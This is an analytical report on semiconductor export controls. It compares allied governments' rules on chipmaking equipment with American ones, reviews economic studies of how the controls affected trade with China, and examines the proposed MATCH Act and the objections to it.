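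BIS says it exempted the named countries because their governments belong to multilateral export control bodies and have the legal authority to control important chipmaking tools, though it does not claim that all of them have used this authority. Many make few of these tools, so BIS gave up little by exempting them. BIS's reasons do not explain why it excluded South Korea, which belongs to the same bodies and had widened its powers four months earlier. CSIS attributes the exclusion to an American judgement that South Korea lacked equivalent controls.

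Suppose a Dutch company and a South Korean company want to sell one of these tools to the same factory in Shanghai. The Dutch company needs a licence from its own government if the tool is on the Dutch or EU list, but it needs no American licence under the equipment version. The South Korean company needs an American licence even if its own government does not require one. If South Korea adopted an equivalent control, South Korean officials would decide whether to license the sale.

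For a country outside the 33, the exemption depends on whether it has an equivalent control, not on how often its officials refuse licence applications. Two governments with identical control lists can still make different decisions about exports to the same factory.

BIS created a separate benefit in September 2024, when it introduced worldwide licence requirements for certain quantum computers, chip technologies and 3D printers. A licence exception called Implemented Export Controls lets exporters send such an item without an individual licence to a country that has an equivalent control on it. Countries qualify item by item, so one could qualify for electron microscopes but not for quantum computers. Japan and the United Kingdom were among the first to qualify. The exception makes it easier for companies in allied countries to buy American technology, whereas the equipment exemption affects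 those countries' sales to China.

The Netherlands adopted similar controls in October 2024. Their entry numbers, such as 3B903, 3C907 and 4A906, match those on the American list. The governments had coordinated this part of their lists closely, but the Dutch version did not include the American rules on jurisdiction.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union has a common list of dual-use goods that require an export licence, but national governments issue the licences and can approve every application. The machines the Netherlands wanted to control in 2023 were not on the common list, so other member states could still allow their export.

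Article 10 of the EU regulation partly addresses this problem by letting one member state rely on another's national list. Suppose a Belgian dealer owns a used ASML 1980i and wants to sell it to China. The machine is on the Dutch national list, but Belgium has not listed it. The Belgian authorities can still require a licence by informing the dealer that the machine may be intended for a use that threatens public security. To do this, they have to know about the sale and choose to intervene.

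The Dutch government told parliament that it was unclear whether other countries would adopt its licence requirement, because only a few countries have such equipment. That is a reasonable explanation for limited interest, but a used machine can also end up in a country that makes none.

In September 2025 the European Commission moved many of these controls to the common EU list. According to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), the Netherlands then withdrew its October 2024 controls, all of which the EU list now covered, and removed items such as the most accurate immersion machines from its chipmaking list for the same reason. The older immersion models stayed on the national list, as did many measuring tools and some deposition and cleaning equipment. Exporters throughout the EU now need a licence for the most accurate machines,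 while sales of the 1980i from other member states still depend on national lists or Article 10.

Germany had also acted alone before this, adding equipment for dry etching and wafer inspection to its national list in July 2024. Officials told CSIS that the aim was to align with American controls. Germany was less willing to restrict components. Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that the government was reluctant to meet an American request to stop Carl Zeiss from shipping certain optical parts to China.

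The United Kingdom has kept its own control list since leaving the EU. In April 2024 it added certain quantum and advanced chip technologies that were not on the multilateral lists. Since 2022 its military end-use control has also applied to China, so officials can require a licence for unlisted goods intended for the Chinese military. It has no general equivalent of the Entity List and uses sanctions to restrict named companies.

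### South Korea

South Korea changed its law later than Japan and the Netherlands. Its Foreign Trade Act had allowed the government to control goods only in line with established multilateral bodies, which could not agree on controls aimed at China. In August 2024 the legislature added "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation" to the permitted grounds for controls. That wording could cover a smaller agreement among chipmaking countries, such as the deal between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. By March 2025 the government had not used the new power to join those three countries in controlling chipmaking equipment.

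South Korea restricts technology exports through a law against industrial leaks. A company that wants to export one of 76 "national core technologies" needs government approval, even if the technology has no military use. The law protects South Korean companies from Chinese competitors more than it helps the United States, but it can have an effect similar to US controls if the government stops a chipmaker from transferring a production process to China.

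The December 2024 American rules left South Korea off the list of exempt countries and brought its exports of high-bandwidth memory to China under American controls. South Korea, which had adopted fewer controls than its allies, therefore left more of the decisions about its companies' exports to Washington.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is a partial exception to the country-neutral approach of most allies, because its Foreign Trade Act treats China as a restricted destination for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment. In June 2025, Taiwan also added 601 organisations to its entity list, including Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Taiwanese companies now need their government's permission to export to either company. A few months before the listing, CSIS had found that no ally publicly restricted Chinese AI and chip companies in the way the United States did.

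TSMC had stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020 because of the American rule, so the listing probably mattered more for Taiwanese suppliers of materials and equipment. It also gave Taiwanese officials a domestic law to enforce.

The listing did not cover other Chinese buyers of AI chips. In June 2026, *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (Taipei Times, 2026) reported that exporting these chips to China without authorisation violated American rules but was not a crime in Taiwan. Officials were considering controls that would apply to every customer in China, according to *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (The Straits Times, 2026). After a tariff deal with the United States, Taiwan has since targeted illicit exports of AI servers with five-year prison terms, according to *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* (Tom's Hardware).

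Under that trade agreement, Taiwan's economy ministry also plans to align local regulations with the foreign direct product rule, according to *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026). This could simply mean requiring a Taiwanese licence for chips leaving Taiwan that the American rule already covers. Copying the rule itself would be a much larger step, because Taiwan would then claim control over goods that foreign factories make with Taiwanese technology.

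Taiwan could also copy more of the American Entity List. In Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026), one researcher argues that Taiwan should review the organisations the United States listed before 2022 and decide which ones to add, rather than add them automatically.

Taiwanese law also requires employees who work on national core technologies to pass a review before travelling to China, and the government has screened Taiwanese investment in Chinese chip factories since 2002. Remote work is harder to control. A Taiwanese research institute found that engineers in Taiwan had helped the Chinese company Bitmain design controlled AI chips without moving to China.

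### Which tools they matched

Allied governments have mostly matched the American controls on items. The table compares their main powers. Its details on end-use controls and restrictions on people come largely from CSIS's 2025 survey.

| Government | Item list beyond multilateral agreements | End-use control | Entity list | Reexport control | Control of persons | Foreign direct product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
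| United States | Yes | Weapons, military uses, supercomputers and advanced chip production | Yes | Yes | Yes, including support for advanced chip factories | Yes |
| Netherlands | Yes, chipmaking tools since 2023 | Weapons, military uses and cyber-surveillance | No | No general control | Weapons and certain military uses | No |
| Japan | Yes, chipmaking tools since 2023 | Weapons and certain military uses | Mainly weapons-related organisations | No general control | Weapons of mass destruction | No |
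| Taiwan | Yes, including 12 equipment categories for China | Weapons of mass destruction | Yes, including Huawei and SMIC since 2025 | No general control | Travel reviews and other laws outside export control | No, but alignment planned |
| South Korea | Power since 2024, not used for chipmaking tools by March 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction | Parties under UN sanctions | No general control | Weapons of mass destruction, plus core-technology law | No |
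| United Kingdom | Yes, some chip technologies since 2024 | Weapons and military uses | No, uses sanctions | No general control | Mainly weapons-related | No |
| European Union | Yes, some chipmaking tools since November 2025 | Weapons, military uses and cyber-surveillance | No, uses sanctions | No general control | Weapons and certain military uses | No |

A licensing office can still influence what happens to a machine after export. The Dutch government, for example, can attach conditions to an export licence to make sure that the machine reaches the stated buyer and that the buyer uses it as promised. These conditions depend on the original licence and do not give the Netherlands the general jurisdiction over later sales that American reexport rules give the United States for goods subject to the EAR.

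### Why the gaps remain

Some governments lack the necessary legal powers. EU export control law does not provide for an entity list, so the EU has to use sanctions, which need the agreement of every member state. German officials told CSIS that they also need sanctions to restrict exports to a single country. But the Netherlands and Japan controlled chipmaking tools under existing laws. CSIS therefore concludes that a lack of legal authority cannot fully explain why they waited until 2023. It leaves open whether the main cause was poor American diplomacy or a lack of political will among the allies.

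Governments also interpret similar powers differently. The United States and its allies can all restrict services that support weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022, BIS told Americans that helping to make advanced chips in China "could involve" such support. Allied governments do not consider ordinary chip production weapons-related, so their powers do not cover an engineer's visit to a Chinese factory.

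This reflects a disagreement about what the controls are for. The Dutch government justifies its controls by citing the military uses of advanced chips, while Rogowsky quotes the American aim of keeping "as large a lead as possible" in chips and AI. Examining each sale makes sense for keeping particular machines away from weapons makers, but a government that wants to hold back an industry also has reason to restrict repairs, staff and supplies for Chinese toolmakers. Allied views of China have hardened, though. In 2023 the Dutch intelligence service called China the greatest threat to the Netherlands' economic security.

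Broad controls are expensive for allies whose chip industries sell heavily to China. China supplied 33 percent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, and ASML expects about 20 percent in 2026, according to IO+ reporting cited in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). A proposed American law would fully ban servicing in China, which ASML's finance chief estimated could reduce the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent. About half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment in the first three quarters of 2024 went to China. China took roughly 60 percent of South Korea's chip exports in 2022, including chips for foreign companies such as Apple that assemble products there.

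The controls that governments adopted often cost their companies little. ASML, for example, expected no effect from either the September 2024 or the April 2025 extension of the Dutch list. That expectation is consistent both with the Dutch government wanting to protect its main exporter and with its own explanation that it chose only the most sensitive equipment, so it does not show which motive mattered more.

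Governments also fear Chinese retaliation. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that closer alignment with Washington would "not be without consequences", and CSIS gives fear of retaliation as one reason for South Korea's caution. In June 2026 China placed 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watch list (Hsiao, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*, 2026). In September Japan protested against Chinese measures that would limit its exports of an important chipmaking chemical (ABC News, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports*, 2026). China cited national security for the June listings, and it is not clear that either step was a response to Japan's chip controls. Even so, other supplier countries can see how much trade they could lose in a dispute with Beijing.

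China can retaliate more easily against a country that acts alone. Rogowsky reports that Dutch officials worried about being the only EU government openly targeting China and pressed for a common European approach. Since November 2025, the EU list has covered the most accurate Dutch immersion machines, but it does not cover the older models that remain on the Dutch list.

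## What happened to trade when controls did not match

From October 2022 until the following summer, the United States restricted many chipmaking tools that Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell to China. Foreign companies sold China far more equipment, which suggests that American rules alone did not hold them back. The American controls probably caused only part of the increase.

The most detailed estimate comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) uses monthly export figures from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. It covers 32 of the six-digit product codes that customs authorities use worldwide: 17 for equipment, 13 for chips and other components, and two for wafers and related chemicals.

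They then matched the codes to four waves of American controls. The waves of June 2020 and August 2022 affected only chips, while those of October 2022 and November 2023 each affected 11 chip codes and five equipment codes. The economists left out additions to the Entity List, which restrict sales to named buyers only.

### Separating the controls from the chip cycle

Chip sales boomed during the pandemic and slumped in 2022, so simply comparing exports before and after a control would be misleading. Bonnet and colleagues instead used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Their two comparison groups were the same products going to other countries and untargeted chip-related products going to China.

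Suppose that sales of a controlled machine to China double, while sales of the same machine to other countries grow by 25 percent. Over the same period, sales of uncontrolled products grow by 20 percent in China and stay flat elsewhere. The estimated effect is:

(2.00 ÷ 1.25) ÷ (1.20 ÷ 1.00) = 1.33, or a rise of 33 percent

Dividing by 1.25 removes the worldwide growth in demand for the machine, and dividing by 1.20 removes the general growth in China's chip-related imports. The method assumes that without the controls, sales of the machine to China would have followed the pattern of these comparison groups.

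By this method, American chip exports to China fell by 21.6 percent, and American equipment exports did not change significantly. The other six exporters sold China 66.2 percent more equipment on average, an increase that Bonnet and colleagues put at roughly $11.45 billion above the annual average before the controls. Results vary widely by exporter. The ranges below are based on the study's standard errors.

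| Exporter | Equipment exports to China | 95 percent range | Chip exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No clear change | −5% to +49% | −22% |
| European Union | +139% | +84% to +211% | No clear change |
| Japan | +65% | +25% to +118% | −16% |
| Singapore | +94% | +31% to +186% | +37% |
| South Korea | No clear change | −16% to +84% | No clear change |
| Malaysia | No clear change | −29% to +72% | No clear change |
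| Taiwan | −38% | −55% to −14% | −26% |

The American and Japanese chip estimates are the weakest of the significant results, since neither meets the usual 5 percent threshold. American chip exports to China had also begun to fall in the second half of 2021, well before the main controls. Ito and Kucheryavyy found no evidence that export controls reduced American exports to China between 2017 and 2021. If the controls did reduce them, the reduction probably began in late 2022.

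The rise in equipment exports is much clearer statistically. It was small at first and became strong about eight months after a control. Bonnet and colleagues associate the October 2022 controls with a 28 percent rise and the November 2023 controls with a 74 percent rise.

### How much of the rise the controls caused

China was spending heavily on new chip factories during these years, and those factories needed machines with or without US restrictions. The comparison with other Chinese imports accounts for only part of this demand. The 17 equipment codes include fans, filters and vacuum pumps, which many other industries also buy, so imports of these goods don't reliably indicate how many etching machines China would have bought anyway.

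Bonnet and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of the controls from changes in China's demand for each product, because the controls hit a given product at the same time for every exporter. In a stricter test, they removed changes in Chinese demand for each broader family of products. The estimated rise fell from 66 percent to 37 percent but remained statistically significant. The lower figure is safer to use, though even it could include some demand unrelated to the controls.

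The product codes are also much broader than the controls. A single code covers machines for making chips and other semiconductor devices, from ASML's newest models to tools for 20-year-old processes. If a Chinese factory could not get an advanced machine and legally bought three older ones instead, the data would show a rise in exports of a "targeted" product. Bonnet and colleagues cite reports that ASML's Chinese customers did buy more of the lithography models still available. Higher spending on equipment therefore does not show that China obtained the machines Washington most wanted to withhold.

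Chinese companies probably made some of these purchases earlier than planned, rather than buying more machines overall. They knew that Washington was pressing the Netherlands and Japan to adopt controls, so they had good reason to buy before the rules changed. A machine bought in 2023 instead of 2026 counts towards the rise, but the later drop in orders falls outside the data. Stockpiling is still a response to the controls, and it gave China the machines sooner.

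In 2023, ASML gave investors another explanation for the shift in its sales towards China. It said it could fill fewer than half of its Chinese orders in the preceding years, when chipmakers everywhere wanted machines, and was now catching up as other customers postponed deliveries. The study's method would count this shift as an effect of the controls.

Customs data also record where a machine was shipped from, not who owns the company that made it. Applied Materials, for example, has a large factory in Singapore, so some of Singapore's 94 percent rise may have been sales by American companies. Similarly, machines that Samsung and SK Hynix bought for their factories in China count as exports to China.

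The absence of allied controls may not fully explain the rise. About 80 of the study's 92 months came before the Dutch controls of September 2023. But the United States first restricted equipment in October 2022, and both the Dutch and Japanese controls were in force for roughly half of the months after that. The larger rise is associated with November 2023, also after both governments had acted. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that coordinated controls may work better than unilateral ones. That is plausible, but their data include a year of partial coordination in which equipment exports to China stayed high, though the allied controls were still narrower or milder than the American ones.

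### Other estimates of the same trade

An earlier study, Hayakawa's (2024) *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, reached quite different results. In monthly data from January 2018 to September 2023, American equipment exports to China fell significantly after October 2022. Dutch exports also fell, but Japanese exports did not change significantly.

The two studies' American results can be reconciled. Hayakawa's equation for American exports controls for China's total demand for each product in each month, so it measures how American sellers did against other countries' sellers of the same product. If American sales are flat while Chinese purchases rise sharply, Hayakawa's method shows a fall and Bonnet and colleagues' method shows no change. Both results fit the import data, in which American companies lost market share in China.

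The Dutch results conflict more. Hayakawa's data include only the first five months of the surge in Dutch exports that began in May 2023. Hayakawa found that the October 2022 controls reduced the average price of Dutch equipment sold to China, but not the quantity. Lower prices would be consistent with Chinese customers switching to older machines, though the mix of buyers or models could have changed for other reasons.

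Broad product codes can also hide a real fall in trade. Hayakawa points out that if only a few goods within a code need a licence, ordinary trade in the others dilutes the effect. In *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*, Kim and Cho reduced this problem by matching the American control list to South Korea's ten-digit codes. They found that Korean semiconductor exports to China fell by 14 percent after October 2022, and memory exports by 32 percent. The 14 percent fall is within the European study's range of error for South Korea's chip exports, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

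The Korean memory figure is hard to attribute to American law, however. The October 2022 rules mainly restricted powerful processors, and the United States did not add high-bandwidth memory until December 2024. Memory prices also collapsed in 2022 as demand fell after the pandemic. If the controls were driving the decline, one would expect the tightening of October 2023 to have had an effect, but Kim and Cho found no significant one.

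### Huawei's suppliers in Japan

The controls on Huawei show more clearly how an American rule affects foreign companies, because they concerned one known buyer. Ando, Hayakawa and Kimura (2024), in *Supply Chain Decoupling*, found no clear sign in broad trade figures that supply chains were separating, but data on detailed product categories did show effects on Japanese exports to China.

Kimura wrote in Asia Times that the August 2020 rule slowed Huawei's production in China, which reduced Japanese exports of parts, especially for wireless equipment. The rule could stop sales of parts it did not cover, because a phone maker that cannot get processors has no use for camera modules. An extraterritorial rule can therefore reduce trade well beyond the goods it covers if it blocks one component that the buyer cannot replace.

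Company data support this account. Hayakawa and Ito, in *The ripple beyond borders*, compared 17 major Japanese Huawei suppliers and their affiliates with similar Japanese companies. The suppliers' exports to China fell in 2020. The fall lasted into 2021 for companies that did a lot of research and development, perhaps because they had customised their parts for Huawei and needed time to adapt them for others. Total sales held steady or rose, so losing a customer did the companies no lasting harm overall.

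The listing of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had the opposite result. Hayakawa reports that Ando and co-authors found a significant rise in Japanese exports of chipmaking inputs to China after December 2020. Washington had put SMIC on the Entity List without the footnote it had given Huawei, so SMIC could turn to Japanese suppliers unless their goods fell under American control for some other reason.

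### Who replaced the American suppliers

The same substitution appears in data on individual companies. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) matched Chinese organisations on American control lists with a database of suppliers and customers. After the United States listed one of their customers, American suppliers ended more relationships with Chinese companies, including companies not on any list. They also formed fewer new relationships. The paper reports this decline as 60 to 68 percent, but its coefficients imply about 40 percent.

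The American companies did not find enough new customers at home or in allied countries to make up for this over the next three years. Their revenue fell by more than 8 percent relative to similar companies. Their share prices fell by about 2.5 percent in the weeks after a listing, and the affected suppliers lost a combined $130 billion in market value.

The listed Chinese companies adjusted better. They formed more relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Revenue at their existing suppliers in allied regions, including the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, rose by about 14 to 17 percent relative to similar companies, but those suppliers' profitability did not change significantly.

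The figure covers each company's revenue from all its customers, so Crosignani and colleagues could not see how much of the increase came from the listed Chinese buyers. This weakens the evidence of substitution. They also treated foreign companies as exempt from American controls unless they had significant operations in the United States, which is wrong for companies that the foreign direct product rule covers. As they note, that mistake would tend to hide a rise in revenue rather than create one.

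Supporters of the controls can acknowledge these losses and still disagree about what they mean for the policy. CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?* argues that a company's position relative to its foreign competitors matters more than its lost sales, and that controls must also block foreign sources to be effective. On that view, allied suppliers' gains are a worse sign for the policy than American suppliers' losses, because China gets its equipment anyway and the competitors grow.

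### ASML and Tokyo Electron

ASML's annual reports show how large these gains could be. Its revenue from China rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023, €10.2 billion in 2024 and about €10.8 billion in 2025. That was nearly four times the 2022 figure, even though the Dutch government had extended its controls twice by then. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, made about 44 percent of its sales in China in the year to March 2024, up from roughly a quarter the year before.

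ASML expects China's share of its revenue to fall in 2026, but that would not necessarily mean the controls had worked after a delay. Chinese factories may have finished stockpiling or found domestic suppliers, and the share would also fall if customers elsewhere bought more machines for the AI boom.

### Missing rules or weak enforcement

Bonnet and colleagues read the rise in foreign equipment exports as a sign of "limited indirect enforcement" of American policy abroad, but few American rules applied to most of these sales. Before December 2024, no version of the foreign direct product rule covered chipmaking tools for Chinese buyers in general, so Japanese companies could usually sell machines with little American content without an American licence. The data end four months before BIS tried to close this gap, so they cannot show whether the newer rule works.

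Japan's own controls could cover items that the American ones missed. Kimura notes in *Global Supply Chains under Geopolitical Tensions* (2024) that Japan's controls were meant to include items made without American technology. Japanese officials therefore do not need to trace a machine's parts or the tools used to make them.

American rules restrained foreign suppliers of some chips even without a matching control, as when TSMC stopped making Huawei's processors. Taiwan's 26 percent fall in chip exports is weaker evidence of this effect. The controls affected 11 of the study's 13 codes for chips and components, leaving few untargeted chips for comparison. Hayakawa found no significant change in Taiwan's main category of chip exports. Some electronics assembly has also moved from China to Vietnam and India, along with its demand for Taiwanese chips.

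Trade figures from 2025 onwards could provide a fairer test for equipment. South Korea and Singapore are not on BIS's list of countries exempt from the December 2024 rule. If the rule works without allied adoption, both countries should have sold less of the advanced equipment it covers to China, even where their own governments had no equivalent control.

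## The MATCH Act and pressure on allies to align

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in the House and the Senate. It would give allied governments 150 days to stop their companies from selling and servicing certain chipmaking tools in China. If a government missed the deadline, American officials would have to impose the controls themselves.

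Washington had pressed its allies before, but without a public deadline or a fixed penalty. BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan from its December 2024 equipment rules, even though both could still approve sales that BIS would refuse. The MATCH Act would take away much of BIS's freedom to make such compromises.

### The timetable

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the head of BIS and the Secretary of State would start talks with allies as soon as the bill became law. They would then face these deadlines:

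| Days after enactment | What the officials must do |
|---|---|
| 60 | Give Congress a list of the equipment and facilities to control |
| 90 | Brief Congress on the talks, possible incentives and the allies that have not acted |
| 150 | Certify that all allied supplier countries have matched the controls, or name those that have not and extend American controls to them |
| 180 | Report to Congress and certify that all the covered sales and servicing need an American or allied licence, under a policy of denial |
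| 240 | Complete the day-150 steps, if the officials have used the one extension |

If the president signed the bill on December 31, 2026, day 150 would be May 30, 2027.

Under the MATCH Act, an ally would have to refuse licences for the covered equipment throughout China, and for a much wider range of goods and services at certain facilities, or adopt policies with the same practical effect. Adding machines to a control list would not be enough. BIS's current exemption has no such condition. To match the American controls, Dutch officials would have to give up their discretion to approve individual sales.

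If a country missed the deadline, American officials would have to claim jurisdiction over the covered equipment and components it exports. They could do so directly, for example through the foreign direct product rule, or forbid the use of essential American components in that equipment.

Certification requires every supplier country to comply. Supplier countries include any country that makes covered equipment or components, except the "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and any other arms-embargoed countries the Secretary of State adds). Germany could therefore count because it makes optics for ASML. If only Germany missed the deadline, the officials could not certify compliance, but the new export controls would apply only to Germany.

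The officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. To do so, they would have to certify that allied governments were taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and that the delay served American security despite the risk of Chinese stockpiling. The secretaries of defence and energy would have to agree. The extension would not move the day-180 report, so officials who used it could have to certify that controls were in place while an ally was still writing them.

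Even 240 days would be tight. The Netherlands took about seven months after the January 2023 understanding to put its first controls into effect, even though it already had the legal power to control equipment. A servicing ban might need new legislation in both the Netherlands and Japan.

If a country complied later, American officials could lift or relax the controls on its exports, but they would not have to. If they then found that the country had materially weakened its own controls, they would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days. The act would expire five years after enactment, and a country that had matched it through a permanent law would then have to decide whether to keep that law.

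### Equipment, chips and servicing

The bill covers tools that no country of concern makes in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. It also requires officials to include all deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines, cryogenic etching tools, cobalt deposition equipment, and tools that make vertical connections through silicon.

The Netherlands already requires licences for immersion machines as old as ASML's 1970i and 1980i, so the main change for those models would be that officials could no longer approve sales to Chinese-owned factories.

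The MATCH Act requires as slight an American connection for jurisdiction as BIS's December 2024 equipment rules do. A foreign-made item is subject to US jurisdiction if it meets the foreign direct product test, if controlled American content makes up more than zero percent of its value, or if it contains a chip that was "presumptively" designed or produced with American technology, software or equipment.

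BIS can amend its own regulations, whereas Congress would put the zero threshold and the presumption about chips into a statute.

The list of facilities is also broad, covering advanced chip factories in China and any facility linked to Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and Hua Hong, or any Chinese toolmaker. Supporters want to include older factories because a company could buy a machine for use there and later move it to an advanced production line, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* explains. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that new subsidiaries would be covered automatically, whereas the Commerce Department now judges them individually and can approve licences.

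Read literally, the definition also covers facilities anywhere in the world that belong to a company with a joint research agreement with a Chinese toolmaker. A foreign chipmaker that helped a Chinese company test an etching machine could have its own factories added to the list.

The bill generally exempts factories that already exist in China and remain under foreign ownership, which should protect the Samsung and SK Hynix plants.

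The ban on servicing, which covers repairs, calibration, training, software updates and remote troubleshooting, could have the fastest effect. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at chip factories, and some experts think China's advanced tools would all be inoperable within a year without them. The tools would probably last longer than that, since the factories can take parts from idle machines and hire experienced engineers. But a servicing ban would still gradually reduce the output of existing production lines, which a ban on new sales would leave running.

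### From two bills to the defence bill

Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim and Republicans Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch introduced the Senate version, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, its sponsors describe the same 150-day deadline and American fallback as in the House bill.

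Few bills of this kind pass alone, so supporters turned to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. In July, an article posted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) reported significant opposition in the technology industry to the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. The House approved a defence bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

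On December 8, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, released the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which includes a version of the MATCH Act. *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), in the South Korean newspaper 부산일보, reports that this version keeps the 150-day deadline, the extension of American controls to allies that do not match them, and the exemption for existing foreign-owned factories. It names ASML's immersion machines, as the April bill did in effect, and adds advanced bonding machines, which join chips together in a package. The addition matters to the Netherlands and South Korea because the Dutch company Besi and the South Korean company Hanmi are leading makers of bonding machines.

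Chris McGuire, a White House official under President Biden who supported the April bill, told Reuters that the December version was softer. He said it would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that companies can now sell to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

The House could vote on the defence bill in the week of December 8. The Senate would also have to pass it and the president sign it. Just before the House text came out, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the MATCH Act too broad and said it might have to wait until next year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The act's inclusion in the House text makes a delay less likely but does not rule it out.

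The Megaspeed investigation helped all three chip measures in the defence bill, but it concerned Nvidia processors and has little bearing on whether ASML should be allowed to repair lithography machines.

### The sponsors' case and the objections

Senator Ricketts argues that China uses front companies to evade controls on named buyers, and that stricter rules at home than abroad put American companies "last" (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). Trade data give the second claim some support, since American toolmakers lost market share in China after October 2022.

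The bill would not give American companies those sales back, because it would also require countrywide controls on all covered equipment of American origin. Applied Materials and Lam Research could therefore lose Chinese customers too. The bill would level the field by stopping both American companies and their foreign competitors from selling covered equipment to China. That would still help American companies relative to their competitors and serve the sponsors' other aim of slowing China's chip industry.

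The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders. Stanciuc reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners", and the cabinet said the Netherlands would not let others dictate to it, according to the Dutch news agency ANP's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026). The sponsors can reply that the bill gives the Dutch government time to write its own rules and lets American officials withdraw theirs if it does. That answers the complaint about who issues the licences but not the one about who sets the policy, because the Dutch government could decide how to refuse licences but not whether to.

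The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", as quoted in People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Senator Kim counters in the announcement from Senate Democrats that the bill reinforces diplomacy. The bill requires talks first, but it sets the required result in advance, so an ally that offered to control half of the listed tools would still count as having failed. However, years of talks without a deadline left real differences, particularly on servicing.

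ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that restricting sales would push Chinese competitors to develop their own tools faster. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had argued in April that China could not make its own chips without these machines and probably would not be able to for years. Both could be right, since a ban can hold back Chinese chip production now while giving Chinese toolmakers guaranteed customers. The bill's test for substitutes partly addresses Dassen's objection by focusing on tools that China cannot yet match. But Chinese factories already have good reason to buy domestic tools, because the controls have tightened repeatedly.

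China objects that Washington is dictating policy to sovereign states. *People's Daily Online*, which belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, adds that the United States has no monopoly on chipmaking equipment. The MATCH Act's sponsors would agree with this, since it is why they want allied controls. They can respond to the sovereignty objection by pointing out that China claimed similar powers over foreign-made goods in its October 2025 rare earth rules. This makes China's position inconsistent, but it does not answer a Dutch objection on the same grounds, because the Netherlands has claimed no such powers.

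### Could the United States carry out the threat?

ASML would probably obey an American ban. It makes light sources for its lithography machines in San Diego, has another large factory in Connecticut, and sells to Intel and Micron. BIS could restrict the use of the American light sources even if a court doubted its jurisdiction over the rest of the machine. The main alternative supplier of deep ultraviolet light sources, Gigaphoton, is Japanese, so the pressure on ASML would depend partly on whether Japan aligned with the ban.

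Controls on new machines would be the easiest to enforce. The machines are few and large, and an unlicensed sale for €70 million could bring a civil fine of €140 million. Servicing would be harder to police because much of it takes place inside Chinese factories, so BIS would have to rely on ASML's records and on the company's fear of being caught.

Washington could hardly use its strongest penalty, a denial order, against ASML or TSMC, because doing so would also hurt the American companies that depend on them. The threat against ASML is therefore credible as long as the company complies, but much less credible if Washington has to punish it severely.

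The bill could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, about 70 percent of its 2025 revenue from China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Dassen's lower estimate of 14 to 15 percent of total revenue would be roughly $5.5 billion on 2025 figures. Manufacturing Dive reported that ASML's shares fell after the bill appeared. The company could still replace some of these sales if demand elsewhere stays high. Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron would face losses too.

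The MATCH Act's threat is less effective against the Dutch government because complying would save ASML little money. ASML would lose its sales of covered machines to Chinese-owned factories whether or not the government matched the US controls. Matching them would let the government keep formal authority over exports, but it would also make the government responsible for the ban and might attract Chinese retaliation. If the government refused, it could blame Washington, contest the measure and wait for the act to expire.

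The pressure could also make allies less willing to help Washington with enforcement, where it still needs them. The Dutch government has already restricted ASML's exports at American urging, and it now faces a demand to go further or be overruled. Other governments could conclude that early cooperation does not protect them from later threats.

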